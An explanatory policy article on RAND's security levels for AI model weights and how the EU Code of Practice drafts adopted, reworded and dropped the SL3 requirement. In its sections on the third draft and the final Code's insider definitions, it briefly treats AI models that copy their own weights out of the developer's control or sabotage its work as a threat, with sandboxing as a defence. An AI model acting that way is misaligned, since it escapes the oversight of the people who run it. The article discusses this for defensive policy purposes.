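# RAND security levels in government guidance and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

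## What RAND's security levels are and how a public text can use them

The RAND security levels, SL1 to SL5, are a scale for how well an AI developer protects its model weights against theft. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer is at a given level if its security would probably stop that level's class of attacker, which ranges from hobbyists at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5.

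RAND's security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the nonprofit American research organisation published in May 2024, after an interim report in 2023. The report is mainly for the security teams of AI companies, but the levels also appear in policy documents. One draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI required security level 3 (SL3), and developers cite the levels in their own published policies. Whether an official text that draws on the levels requires anything of a developer depends on which part of RAND's work the drafters used and on the text's legal force.

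### Why theft of the weights matters

Few organisations can afford the computing power, data and research needed to train a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its day). RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids these costs, but still needs the model's architecture (the structural design that the weights fit into) and the computing power to run the model. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

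After a theft, the developer cannot monitor or restrict what the thief does with the model, and cannot take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta and Mistral. Companies have always had a commercial reason to prevent this. RAND adds that future models may be dangerous enough for their theft to become a matter of national security.

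Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture, and training data often come from public sources. Few people who work with the weights need to read them in full, so a developer can provide access through an interface that resists copying.

RAND's security levels cover only the theft of model weights. They do not rate a developer's defences against tampering with a model or misuse through the ordinary product, and they do not apply to a model whose weights the developer has published. A public text about "cybersecurity" for AI will usually cover more than RAND's levels do.

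### Attackers and levels

RAND first sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. Nevo and colleagues define the classes by resources, and the names in the second column are only examples of who might fall into each one.

| Class | RAND's name for it | Comparable to | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
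|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with few resources and significant access |
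| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

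RAND then compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others are methods used by spies and soldiers, such as bribery, getting their own candidate hired, an armed break-in or a military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant vector, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

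The scale rests on structured expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people according to its methodology chapter (31 according to its conclusion), and 14 of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies. The experts agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. The report also gives different counts of the attack vectors that only states can use: eight in the chapter on attacks and "about a dozen" in the summary.

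The five security levels mirror the five classes. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs. At SL2 it can likely stop most professional but opportunistic attacks, though not insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 extends this protection to criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 to most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 concerns the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND defines it more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected developers to need the national security community's help to reach it.

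### The line between SL3 and SL4

Public texts tend to focus on the step from SL3 to SL4, because at SL4 the attacker to defend against is a state and security becomes expensive.

A developer aiming at SL3 has to assume that someone, perhaps an employee, already has access or abilities it did not plan for. RAND therefore recommends limiting the ways to reach the weights. The developer keeps them on dedicated, centrally managed devices and reduces the number of people with access. Staff work with the weights through a software interface that makes copying hard, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also runs an insider threat programme, protects the weights with two independent layers of security, and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems with access to design documents and code. These measures are demanding, but most are stricter versions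 of what a company may already do.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware for the critical protections, so these have to sit in specialised hardware, and the developer may have to change how it sets up data centres. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the system that holds the weights. SL4 also adds confidential computing, a hardware technique for protecting the weights while the model is in use, which RAND described as feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024. The number of security layers rises from two to four. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies and the ability to discover zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about), and the company vets its investors. RAND says SL4 reduces productivity and convenience, and the experts argued most about the most burdensome measures.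 Some called the cap on output rates incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

In RAND's definitions, the attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4, compared with a hundredfold for the steps before and after. The more important difference is that an OC4 attacker has a state behind it. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations of this class a year. A regulator who requires only SL3 is therefore asking for protection against gangs and disgruntled employees, but not against the routine work of a major intelligence service. Given the cost of going further, that may be a sensible choice.

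### The goal and the benchmark

"SL3" can mean either the RAND goal or the RAND benchmark, and this ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in reading public texts. The RAND goal is to stop a particular class of attacker. The RAND benchmark is the list of concrete measures that RAND suggests and estimates to be the minimum for a system that meets the goal.

A developer can meet RAND's benchmark for a security level and still miss the level's goal, or meet the goal without meeting the whole benchmark. At SL3, the goal is a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". The benchmark has dozens of items, including the two security layers, the insider threat programme, and compliance with NIST SP 800-171, an American government standard for protecting sensitive information. If a developer carries out every item, a criminal group might still get in by a route that nobody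 listed, and RAND assumes that unknown attack vectors exist. The SL3 list also includes 802.1X, a protocol for checking devices that join a network. A developer that checks them in another, equally strong way would fail that item while stopping the same attackers. RAND allows for such differences and wants developers to use the benchmarks to spot a security posture that consistently falls short, not one that reaches similar ends by slightly different means.

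An inspector can check each item on the list, but the list will go out of date, and the SL3 benchmark already relies on particular versions of outside standards. The goal stays current for longer, but to check it someone has to judge how a hypothetical attack would turn out. If a clause requires only "SL3", it is unclear whether the developer must meet the list or the goal.

RAND calls its benchmarks "preliminary", says that they "will likely require corrections and adjustments over time", and describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In the summary, Nevo and colleagues add that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard". The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, where some wanted slightly more and some slightly less. On SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. At the extremes, some thought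 the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A text that adopts the SL3 list is therefore using something close to a rough consensus, unlike one that adopts the SL4 list.

RAND also does not recommend that governments adopt the levels. Its urgent recommendations, such as centralising the copies of the weights and reducing the number of people with access, are for AI developers, and it treats government action as outside its scope. It declines to say which models need which level, and notes a lively debate over whether some need securing at all. Still, official use of the levels is not a misuse of the work.

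RAND wanted developers and policymakers to have a shared language, which it says they might need for regulation as well as voluntary commitments.

Later work takes up questions that the 2024 report left open. A separate RAND study examines how compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power and health care get companies to adopt security standards. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a standard for that level.

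On 20 July 2026, RAND also extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the five attacker classes but defines separate "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, with their own security measures. A thief can use stolen weights at once but needs computing power and talent to exploit a stolen insight, which may then remain useful for several generations of models. A developer could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so anyone citing a level in a public text now needs to specify which of the two it covers.

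### Three ways to use the levels

A drafter can require a level outright, as in this invented example: "Providers shall protect the weights of covered models at RAND SL3 or higher." A developer can fail to comply with that requirement, though people could disagree about when it has failed because it is unclear whether SL3 is a goal or a benchmark.

A cited reference is much weaker. The drafter points to RAND's work as worth reading: "Developers may wish to consult RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* when choosing safeguards." A developer could read the report, reject all of it, and still comply with this sentence.

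In unnamed borrowing, the drafter uses RAND's measures or attacker classes without naming RAND, as in "Developers shall secure model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, and shall allow access only through copy-resistant interfaces." This can bind a developer as tightly as a required level, but its source is hard to prove because RAND gathered its measures partly from existing government guidance and the security literature. A text that calls for multifactor authentication, for example, is not evidence that its drafter drew on RAND. Pairing syndicates with insiders, as OC3 does, is better evidence, and several such features in RAND's own wording are better still.

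The force of any of these uses also depends on the kind of document. A statute binds everyone it covers, while a voluntary code doesn't bind developers who stay out, though a legislature can attach legal consequences to joining, as the EU has done. Official guidance is advice from a public body, and a policy statement announces what a government wants or intends. A developer that departs from either does not break the law by that alone. A policy statement that requires a RAND level may therefore change less than a statute that borrows from the levels without naming them.

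### The EU's legal duty and what signing the Code proves

The EU's AI Act is a statute. *Article 55*(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. General-purpose models can serve as the basis for many different AI systems, and those "with systemic risk" are the most advanced or influential among them. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

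Providers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary text published in July 2025, to show that they meet such duties. Article 55(2) lets them rely on a code for this purpose until a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, is available. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities initially assume that it meets the obligations the standard covers. The article attaches no such presumption to a code.

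A company that signs the Code has thus chosen a recognised way to show compliance to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It still has to follow the Code, and its signature is not evidence that its security would stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a state. A company that declines to sign has the same duty under Article 55 and must show compliance some other way.

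Article 55(1)(d) requires "adequate" cybersecurity but does not mention RAND, a security level or any class of attacker. "Adequate" could mean SL2 or SL4, so the Code's drafters had to decide how much more precise to be.

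## How the EU drafts adopted RAND SL3 and the final Code dropped it

The second and third drafts of the Code of Practice set SL3 as the security level for every Signatory (a provider that signs the Code). The second draft, of December 2024, referred to the RAND benchmark, which is the list of measures. The third, of March 2025, referred to the RAND goal, which is the class of attacker to stop. The final Code, of July 2025, dropped SL3, and each Signatory now specifies for itself which attackers its security should stop.

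The drafters gave written reasons for adding SL3 and for switching from the benchmark to the goal. Their reasons for removing SL3 are harder to establish and mostly have to be inferred from the earlier drafts.

The drafters were independent experts the AI Office had chosen to chair and vice-chair four working groups. The group on technical risk mitigation, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, handled security. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives of EU member states, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

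### The first draft set no level

The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). In an opening statement published with the draft, the chairs called their text "light in detail" and said they had added open questions where they wanted help (European Commission, 2024).

Security was one of those areas. The AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a survey on the first draft, asks under Sub-Measure 12.2, "Security mitigations", which cybersecurity standards should apply to models with systemic risk, "depending on the systemic risk indicators and tiers of severity", and how these should differ from the standards in other fields. Respondents had 500 characters for each answer. Later in the survey, the AI Office asks which safety and security measures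 they find disproportionately burdensome and which they find essential. None of the security questions mentions RAND.

The survey closed on 28 November with 354 submissions. Three weeks later, in the second draft, the chairs wrote that they would "specify a level" because respondents had wanted more concrete mitigations. This implies that the first draft had not required a RAND level, although it may have mentioned RAND's report.

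The survey question also shows that the AI Office was open to standards that rise with a model's risk, but the chairs chose a single level for all models with systemic risk.

### Three versions of the commitment

The table compares the security commitment in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The entry for the final text is based on a rendering by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and has compared developers' safety frameworks with the Code.

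| | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final Code, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND level for all Signatories | "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | None |
| SL4 | Encouraged if the provider expects states to attempt theft | Mandatory if the provider reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | None |
| Attackers | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | Well-resourced, motivated non-state attackers, including human and AI insiders | The threat actors that the Signatory specifies |
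| Assets | Unreleased weights and associated assets, such as unreleased algorithmic insights | Unreleased weights and any unreleased information critical to training, such as insights, data or code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| Force | A commitment to SL3; no duty to reach SL4 | A commitment to SL3; a conditional duty to reach SL4 | A commitment to adequate protection and to setting a goal |

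The preamble to both drafts states that, even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

### The second draft and the SL3 benchmark

Commitment 12 of the second draft set two security standards in one sentence. Signatories had to put in place security "designed to thwart" theft by capable non-state attackers and insiders, which is close to RAND's description of OC3. That security also had to be in line with the SL3 benchmark. A provider could meet one standard but not the other, and the chairs did not say which would take precedence.

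"Designed to thwart" is also weaker than RAND's test. RAND places a system at SL3 if it can likely stop these attackers. Read strictly, the commitment only required Signatories to design their security for that purpose and take a list of measures, even if that security was unlikely to work.

The chairs then listed, under five headings, what a Signatory's security "will include". A Signatory had to keep a register of every device and location that stores weights, use dedicated devices for storage, and encrypt the weights with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a chip that protects cryptographic keys). It had to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might get access, run frequent exercises in which friendly attackers test the defences, and commission frequent security reviews from an accredited third party. Its security also had to match standards such as ISO/IEC 27001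 and NIST 800-53, general catalogues of information security controls.

These lists partly overlap with RAND's SL3 benchmark. They omit two of RAND's requirements, which are two independent layers of security around the weights and approval from more than one person for sensitive actions. But they include confidential computing "once available and practical", which RAND introduces only at SL4. A provider that worked through the chairs' lists would therefore still have had to compare its security with RAND's report. How closely it had to match the benchmark was a matter of judgement, because the commitment says "in line with" and RAND tolerates small departures.

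The draft also included numerical targets, which the chairs called potential key performance indicators. One was that 100% of copies and versions of unreleased weights should have the listed protections. It appears twice, the second time under a measure about providers' public disclosures, where it doesn't belong. The chairs acknowledged that they had worked in a short time and that significant changes were likely.

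A bigger problem was that RAND's 2024 levels rate only the protection of weights, while Commitment 12 also covered "associated assets such as unreleased algorithmic insights". Some of RAND's measures, such as background checks, carry over easily to insights, but others rely on the size of the weights and do little to protect an insight that an engineer can memorize. The draft did not define SL3 protection for insights, and nobody else had until RAND published a separate scale for them in July 2026.

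The chairs encouraged but did not require Signatories to act on SL4, so a provider that expected a state to try to steal its weights could stay at SL3 and still comply.

The chairs wrote that, in response to the requests for concreteness, they had picked a level that they "believe to be appropriate for Signatories" and that they expected feedback on it. They did not explain why they chose SL3, and RAND's report could not settle the question because Nevo and colleagues had declined to say which models need which level. Two plausible reasons are that SL4 costs more and is harder to reach, and that experts roughly agreed on the SL3 measures, but the chairs mention neither.

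### From the benchmark to the goal

The AI Office received 336 submissions on the second draft. Commitment II.7 of the third draft required Signatories to protect their weights and associated assets "so as to meet at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The chairs deliberately changed "benchmark" to "goal". They wrote that they had adopted an "outcome-based approach" after receiving feedback about how prescriptive the security measures were. A sample safety framework by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also uses the phrase "RAND SL3 security goal".

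The chairs rewrote the lists to match. Most of the items from December remain, but as "illustrative examples" of how to meet the goal. For example, a provider that kept its encryption keys on an equally secure device other than the one listed would have departed from a listed measure in the second draft. Under the third, it could keep that device and argue that a criminal syndicate would still fail to get the weights.

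The third draft gave providers more freedom, but they would have had to make that argument for their security as a whole, and completing a list would no longer have been enough. The draft was thus easier on companies with unusual but good security, and potentially harder on companies that would have done only what was on the list.

It was also harder to check, because an inspector who cannot tick off measures needs other evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks or an outside review. The chairs loosened their demands for such evidence at the same time. The second draft required every Signatory to commission frequent reviews from an accredited third party. The third still required Signatories to test their security, but listed a review by an independent outsider only as one example of how to do so, "as necessary to mitigate systemic risks". It also dropped the word "accredited" and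 the numerical targets. As a partial counterweight, the chairs required Signatories to include any available external security reviews, as far as confidentiality allowed, in the Model Report, the document in which a provider reports a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office.

In the second draft, the chairs had already defended outcomes over fixed lists for safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They argued that a fixed set could become outdated or even counterproductive. They still wrote lists for security in that draft, perhaps because cybersecurity has established standards to draw on and the safety of AI models has few. By March they had applied the same reasoning to security too.

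The third draft still required Signatories to choose measures in line with current technical standards under each of the five headings, with NIST 800-53 as the recurring example. The chairs also let Signatories set priorities, for instance by protecting later versions of a model in training more heavily than earlier ones, which pose less risk.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives RAND's terms little legal definition. The glossary of its safety and security section explains 33 terms, including "deception" and "milestone", but not SL3, SL4 or OC4. For those, the document that lists the commitments links to RAND's report, but the commitment does not specify an edition. If RAND had revised its definition of SL3, Signatories could reasonably have disagreed about whether their duty had changed too.

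The phrase "or equivalent" appears in the main commitment and in the clause on SL4, but the five detailed measures refer to the SL3 goal without it. The chairs presumably wanted to allow other scales that describe a comparable attacker. They did not say who would decide whether two scales were comparable.

### A stricter rule on SL4

The chairs relaxed the SL3 requirement but tightened the provision on SL4. In the December draft, Signatories "are encouraged" to aim for SL4. In the third draft, from March, Measure II.7.8 states that they "shall" implement security in line with at least the SL4 goal "if they reasonably foresee security threats from RAND OC4-level adversaries". The chairs' summary of changes does not mention this, although it may have been the most expensive change in the commitment.

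Whether the condition was met would have depended largely on what a provider could reasonably foresee. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations routinely. The leading AI companies hold some of the most valuable files in the world, so a security chief at one of them would struggle to sign a statement that no such attack was foreseeable. These companies would probably have met the condition from the start, making SL4 their minimum in practice. They would then have faced the costs of SL4, though they would have been free to look for cheaper ways to reach the goal.

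The main commitment mentions SL5 in the phrase "higher security goals (e.g. RAND SL4 or SL5)", but no measure specifies when a Signatory would have to reach SL5.

The chairs also added AI systems to the insider attackers, including models that copy their own weights out of the developer's control or sabotage its work. They said this was to account for models that go rogue while the developer uses them internally. RAND describes attackers by their budget, staff, working time and access, which suits people better than a model already running on the developer's servers. The chairs suggested that providers could run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but RAND's 2024 scale provides no clear way to determine whether this would bring a provider to SL3 against its own model.

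### What the final Code removed

The chairs had planned to finish the Code by 2 May 2025, the date in the AI Act, but the final version appeared on 10 July. Security is now Commitment 6, in which signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Article 55 of the AI Act also uses the word "adequate". The chairs had used SL3 to make that word more precise in the two previous drafts, but they dropped SL3 from the final text.

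The final Code drops the required level and any call to move up to SL4. Its commitment now covers models and physical infrastructure, following the wording of Article 55, and no longer names algorithmic insights, training data or training code. This narrower scope at least avoids applying a scale for weights to assets that RAND had not rated.

The final Code replaces the RAND level with a Security Goal that each Signatory sets. In the Future of Life Institute's rendering of Measure 6.1, the goal specifies the threat actors that the Signatory's security should protect against. RAND also builds its levels by starting with the attacker and then choosing measures. The chairs had used the phrase "security goal" in March when referring to RAND, and the final Code's wording probably comes from the third draft. Starting from the attacker is common in security, so the method alone would be weak evidence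 that the Code borrowed from RAND.

The third draft would have held all Signatories to the same minimum, RAND SL3. Under the final text, each Signatory can describe the attackers it defends against in its own terms, which makes security goals harder to compare. Signatories can still consult RAND's report, but setting a goal without reference to its levels does not in itself breach Commitment 6.

### Why the level disappeared

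According to the chairs' notes, respondents to the first draft wanted more concrete mitigations, and the chairs then named SL3. Respondents to the second draft found the measures too prescriptive, and the chairs kept SL3 but no longer required Signatories to follow the lists. The European Commission reported in March 2025 that the chairs saw a need to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology evolves.

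The chairs' notes on security refer only to "feedback" and do not identify the respondents. On a different commitment in the third draft, the chairs attribute a complaint about paperwork to "many stakeholders, in particular providers". Providers had the most obvious interest in looser security rules, but saying that only they asked for them would be a guess. The AI Office told respondents to its first survey that it would keep their answers confidential, so the public usually learns of a particular objection only if the respondent releases it.

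Prescriptiveness is also a poor explanation for the last step, because the chairs had already turned the lists of measures into examples by March. The remaining RAND material mostly described the attackers, and providers could choose how to stop them. Anyone who still objected to the SL3 goal was objecting to having a common minimum, to how high it was, or to its coming from RAND.

The rule on SL4 is one possible reason the final Code dropped the RAND levels. If large providers read it as a requirement to withstand foreign intelligence services, they had a strong reason to oppose the RAND levels as a whole, and replacing the levels with a goal that each Signatory sets would have removed the problem. The timing fits this explanation, since the rule was mandatory only in the draft before the final version, but no statement by the chairs confirms it.

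Another possible reason for dropping SL3 is legal. The chairs used the AI Act as their guide to what the Code could cover, and in the third draft they had already cut back a duty to publish safety documents "to better align with the AI Act". The final commitment stays close to the wording of Article 55, which is equally consistent with cautious legal advice and with a wish for shorter text.

RAND's status may have mattered as well. The chairs' drafting principles call for attention to international approaches, such as the standards and metrics of AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations. RAND is neither, and it had itself warned against using its levels as a standard. This made the levels an awkward basis for a European compliance text, though the chairs had still used SL3 in the December and March drafts.

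### Whether the Code should have named a level

The main argument for naming a level is that it gives every provider the same target. Providers then know what to build, and the AI Office can compare them. The chairs' principles in the third draft state that providers "should have a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". Security is also expensive and slows researchers down, so a company that spends heavily on it may lose ground to a rival that does not. A shared minimum reduces this disadvantage, at least among companies that sign the Code.

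Critics of the second draft were right to object to the RAND benchmark, where the case for flexibility is strongest. A legal text that relied on RAND's provisional list of measures would either go out of date or change whenever RAND revised the list. The chairs had also promised to avoid unnecessary use of proxies, and a list of measures is a proxy for the real aim of preventing theft.

The same objections are much weaker against SL3's goal, which dates more slowly than the list. The goal is harder to verify, but dropping SL3 did not make assessment any easier, because a Security Goal under the final Code is also a statement about attackers. The AI Office still has to judge whether the provider's measures would stop them.

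A better objection to the SL3 goal is that it ignored differences between models. Both drafts set the same minimum for every model with systemic risk, whatever a thief could do with it. If a model is no more capable than one anybody can download, guarding its weights against a criminal syndicate protects the company's investment but does little for public safety. The AI Office's first survey had pointed towards a sliding scale, and the chairs could have written one, with SL3 for some models and SL2 or SL4 for others. They would then have had to judge which capabilities call for which level, and RAND offered no help with that.

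The chairs drafted on the assumption that only a few providers, all near the frontier, would ever have models with systemic risk. Protection from criminals and disgruntled employees is a modest demand for such companies, and most would have commercial reasons to want it anyway. The objection would carry more weight if the category grew to include smaller firms with older models.

Because Signatories set their own security goal, a provider of a modest model can avoid unnecessary expense and a provider of a dangerous one can aim well above SL3, though nothing in the commitment's wording ensures that the latter will. The AI Office can no longer cite an SL3 requirement if it believes a company has set its goal too low, and must instead argue from the rest of the Code and the word "adequate".

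## What the final Code requires for security, step by step

The final Code no longer mentions SL3, but it still requires Signatories to defend against much the same attackers. Its glossary defines two kinds of attacker that every Security Goal must cover, and the definitions closely follow RAND's description of OC3, the class that SL3 is meant to stop. This limits the choice of attackers that Measure 6.1, read alone, seems to leave to each Signatory. Part of the third draft's common minimum has therefore survived, though the Code does not attribute it to RAND.

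A Signatory first checks whether Commitment 6 covers its model, then defines a Security Goal, puts measures in place to meet it, and finally explains the result to the AI Office in its Model Report. The Code names RAND's report only in this last step, as an example of relevant guidance.

### The duty and the exemption

Commitment 6 requires "adequate" security, meaning security good enough that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access or unauthorised release of the model are "acceptable". Under Commitment 4, the Signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the main risks, such as help with biological weapons, it defines tiers based on what the model can do, and it has to justify how it uses them. It may develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin to account for the chance that someone gets around its security.

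This makes "adequate" more specific than it is in Article 55, but the provider decides much of what it means. A provider that tolerates more risk can treat weaker security as adequate, as long as it can defend its criteria.

The final Code (Samwald et al.) exempts a model from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This removes the clearest cases of wasted effort under the drafts' uniform SL3 minimum. Whenever a developer publishes the weights of a stronger model, the closed models below it also become exempt, without any change to the text. A model that only equals the best downloadable one must still meet the commitment.

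The comparison may be difficult because the Code does not specify which capabilities count. A model could be worse than a downloadable rival at programming but better at virology. The sensible reading is that such a model is not "inferior", since the Code's recitals say every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of mitigating systemic risk. Under the glossary, the comparison is between single versions of a model, so a provider cannot exempt a whole family of versions just because one of them is inferior.

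The duty covers the model's entire life, including development before release, and ends only when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A provider that takes a model off the market must still protect any remaining copies, such as an old one on a backup server.

### The minimum Security Goal

Under Measure 6.1, the Signatory specifies the threat actors that its security is "intended to protect against", "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". It must consider at least its models' current and expected capabilities.

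The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing "the minimum required", whereas in ordinary English the word often introduces examples. A Security Goal that leaves out criminal groups or insiders therefore does not comply.

The glossary describes non-state external threats as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million, with "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure" but no access to the target. RAND defines the outside attackers in OC3 by the same staffing, time, infrastructure and lack of access, but with a budget of $1 million instead of €1 million. These similarities are too specific to be a coincidence, especially as the two previous drafts required SL3 by name.

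RAND's and the Code's definitions of insiders overlap too. Both mention a senior member of the research team, disgruntled employees and industrial espionage. The Code adds senior management, accidental leaks and AI models that copy their own weights. RAND assumes that an insider has far fewer resources and less expertise than an outside criminal group, while the Code sets no such limit.

A Security Goal that covers only SL2's attackers therefore does not comply with the Code, because SL2 covers neither insiders nor well-funded criminal groups. The AI Office could cite the glossary to object to such a goal, without arguing about the word "adequate".

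The result is close to the SL3 goal but not identical. RAND's test is whether a system "can likely thwart" its attackers. A Signatory must implement measures that "meet" its Security Goal, but the Code does not specify how likely they must be to succeed. RAND's "likely" is also imprecise, but it rules out a system that would probably fail. The Code is also broader in scope, since Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access and physical infrastructure as well as theft of the weights.

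The Code borrows RAND's attacker class in Measure 6.1 and the glossary without naming RAND. For signatories, this has more force than the Code's later explicit citation of RAND.

### State attackers

The Code contains no equivalent definition for states. A Security Goal can cover a foreign intelligence service only as one of the "other expected threat actors", a phrase the glossary does not define.

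In the third draft, a provider had to meet the SL4 goal if it could reasonably foresee OC4 attackers. The final Code's "expected" is arguably narrower than "foreseeable", because a provider can foresee an attack without expecting it. It is also unclear whose expectation counts. If it is the provider's, a company could exclude state attackers by declaring that it does not expect them. Few leading developers could exclude them if the test is what a reasonable security expert would expect.

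The case for including states is strongest for the most dangerous models. Measure 6.1 requires the provider to consider what its models can do and will soon be able to do, and a more capable model is a more attractive target. Commitment 6 also requires the risk from theft to be acceptable, whoever the thief is. A state could use a stolen model for cyberattacks at scale. For some biological risks, a major state plausibly gains little from the model because it already has weapons scientists, but the stolen weights could still spread further.

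A provider that includes states in its Security Goal still has to decide which state operations it means. Unlike RAND, the Code does not separate routine state operations from top-priority ones, so a Security Goal that mentions "state actors" could refer to either.

### From the goal to the measures

Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate security mitigations to meet the Security Goal", including those in Appendix 4. The appendix lists 25 objectives in five groups that cover general security, storage of unreleased weights, interfaces to the weights, insiders, and assurance that the security works. Each objective comes with one or more measures, such as sandboxes around a model to reduce the risk that it copies itself out.

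A Signatory must meet the objective of each listed measure, but it may replace the measure with another that achieves the same objective, for instance because its computer systems differ from those the drafters had in mind. The final text is therefore less strict than the second draft, which made its lists binding, and stricter than the third, which gave measures as examples.

The appendix is a minimum, and the measures as a whole still have to meet the Security Goal. A provider that carries out every item has not complied with Measure 6.2 if a criminal group could still copy the weights without much trouble.

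The provider may also stage its measures "appropriately" as the model becomes more capable. An early version from the first weeks of training can have lighter protection than the finished model. The Code sets no timetable, but Measure 1.1 requires the provider's safety framework to describe which security measures it would need at each risk tier, so the provider writes its own schedule and has to follow it.

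### Appendix 4 compared with RAND's benchmark

The table lists twelve measures from Appendix 4, each with the lowest level at which RAND includes the same measure or its nearest equivalent. RAND's levels are cumulative, so everything at SL2 is also part of SL3.

| Measure in Appendix 4 | Lowest RAND level | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting weights with at least 256-bit security | SL2 | RAND accepts 128-bit encryption at SL1 |
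| Keeping encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module | SL2 (nearest match) | RAND asks for a key management system and mentions these chips only at SL1, for securing devices |
| Registry of all devices and locations that store weights | SL2 (nearest match) | RAND monitors copies at SL2 and confines them to a few central locations at SL3 |
| Bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) | SL2 | The Code requires them only "as appropriate" |
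| Independent external security reviews | SL2 | RAND makes them mandatory; the Code attaches conditions |
| 802.1X authentication for devices on the network | SL3 | None of substance |
| Output rate limiting on interfaces to the weights | SL3 | RAND extends the limits to all connections at SL4 and enforces them in hardware |
| Few people with access through unhardened interfaces | SL3 | RAND suggests numbers; the Code does not |
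| Background checks | SL3 | RAND checks all employees; the Code covers people who might reach the weights |
| Inspecting sites for intruders and unauthorised devices | SL3 | RAND suggests hourly and monthly sweeps; the Code requires "regular" inspections |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | RAND adds "when available"; the Code adds "as appropriate" |
| Personnel integrity testing | SL4 | RAND suggests "occasional" tests; the Code requires "periodic" ones |

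Two entries are approximate. Storing keys on a Trusted Platform Module is more specific than anything RAND requires for the keys. A registry of every copy goes beyond SL2, where RAND accepts that some copies inside the company's network may be untracked, but falls short of SL3, where staff cannot simply make another copy.

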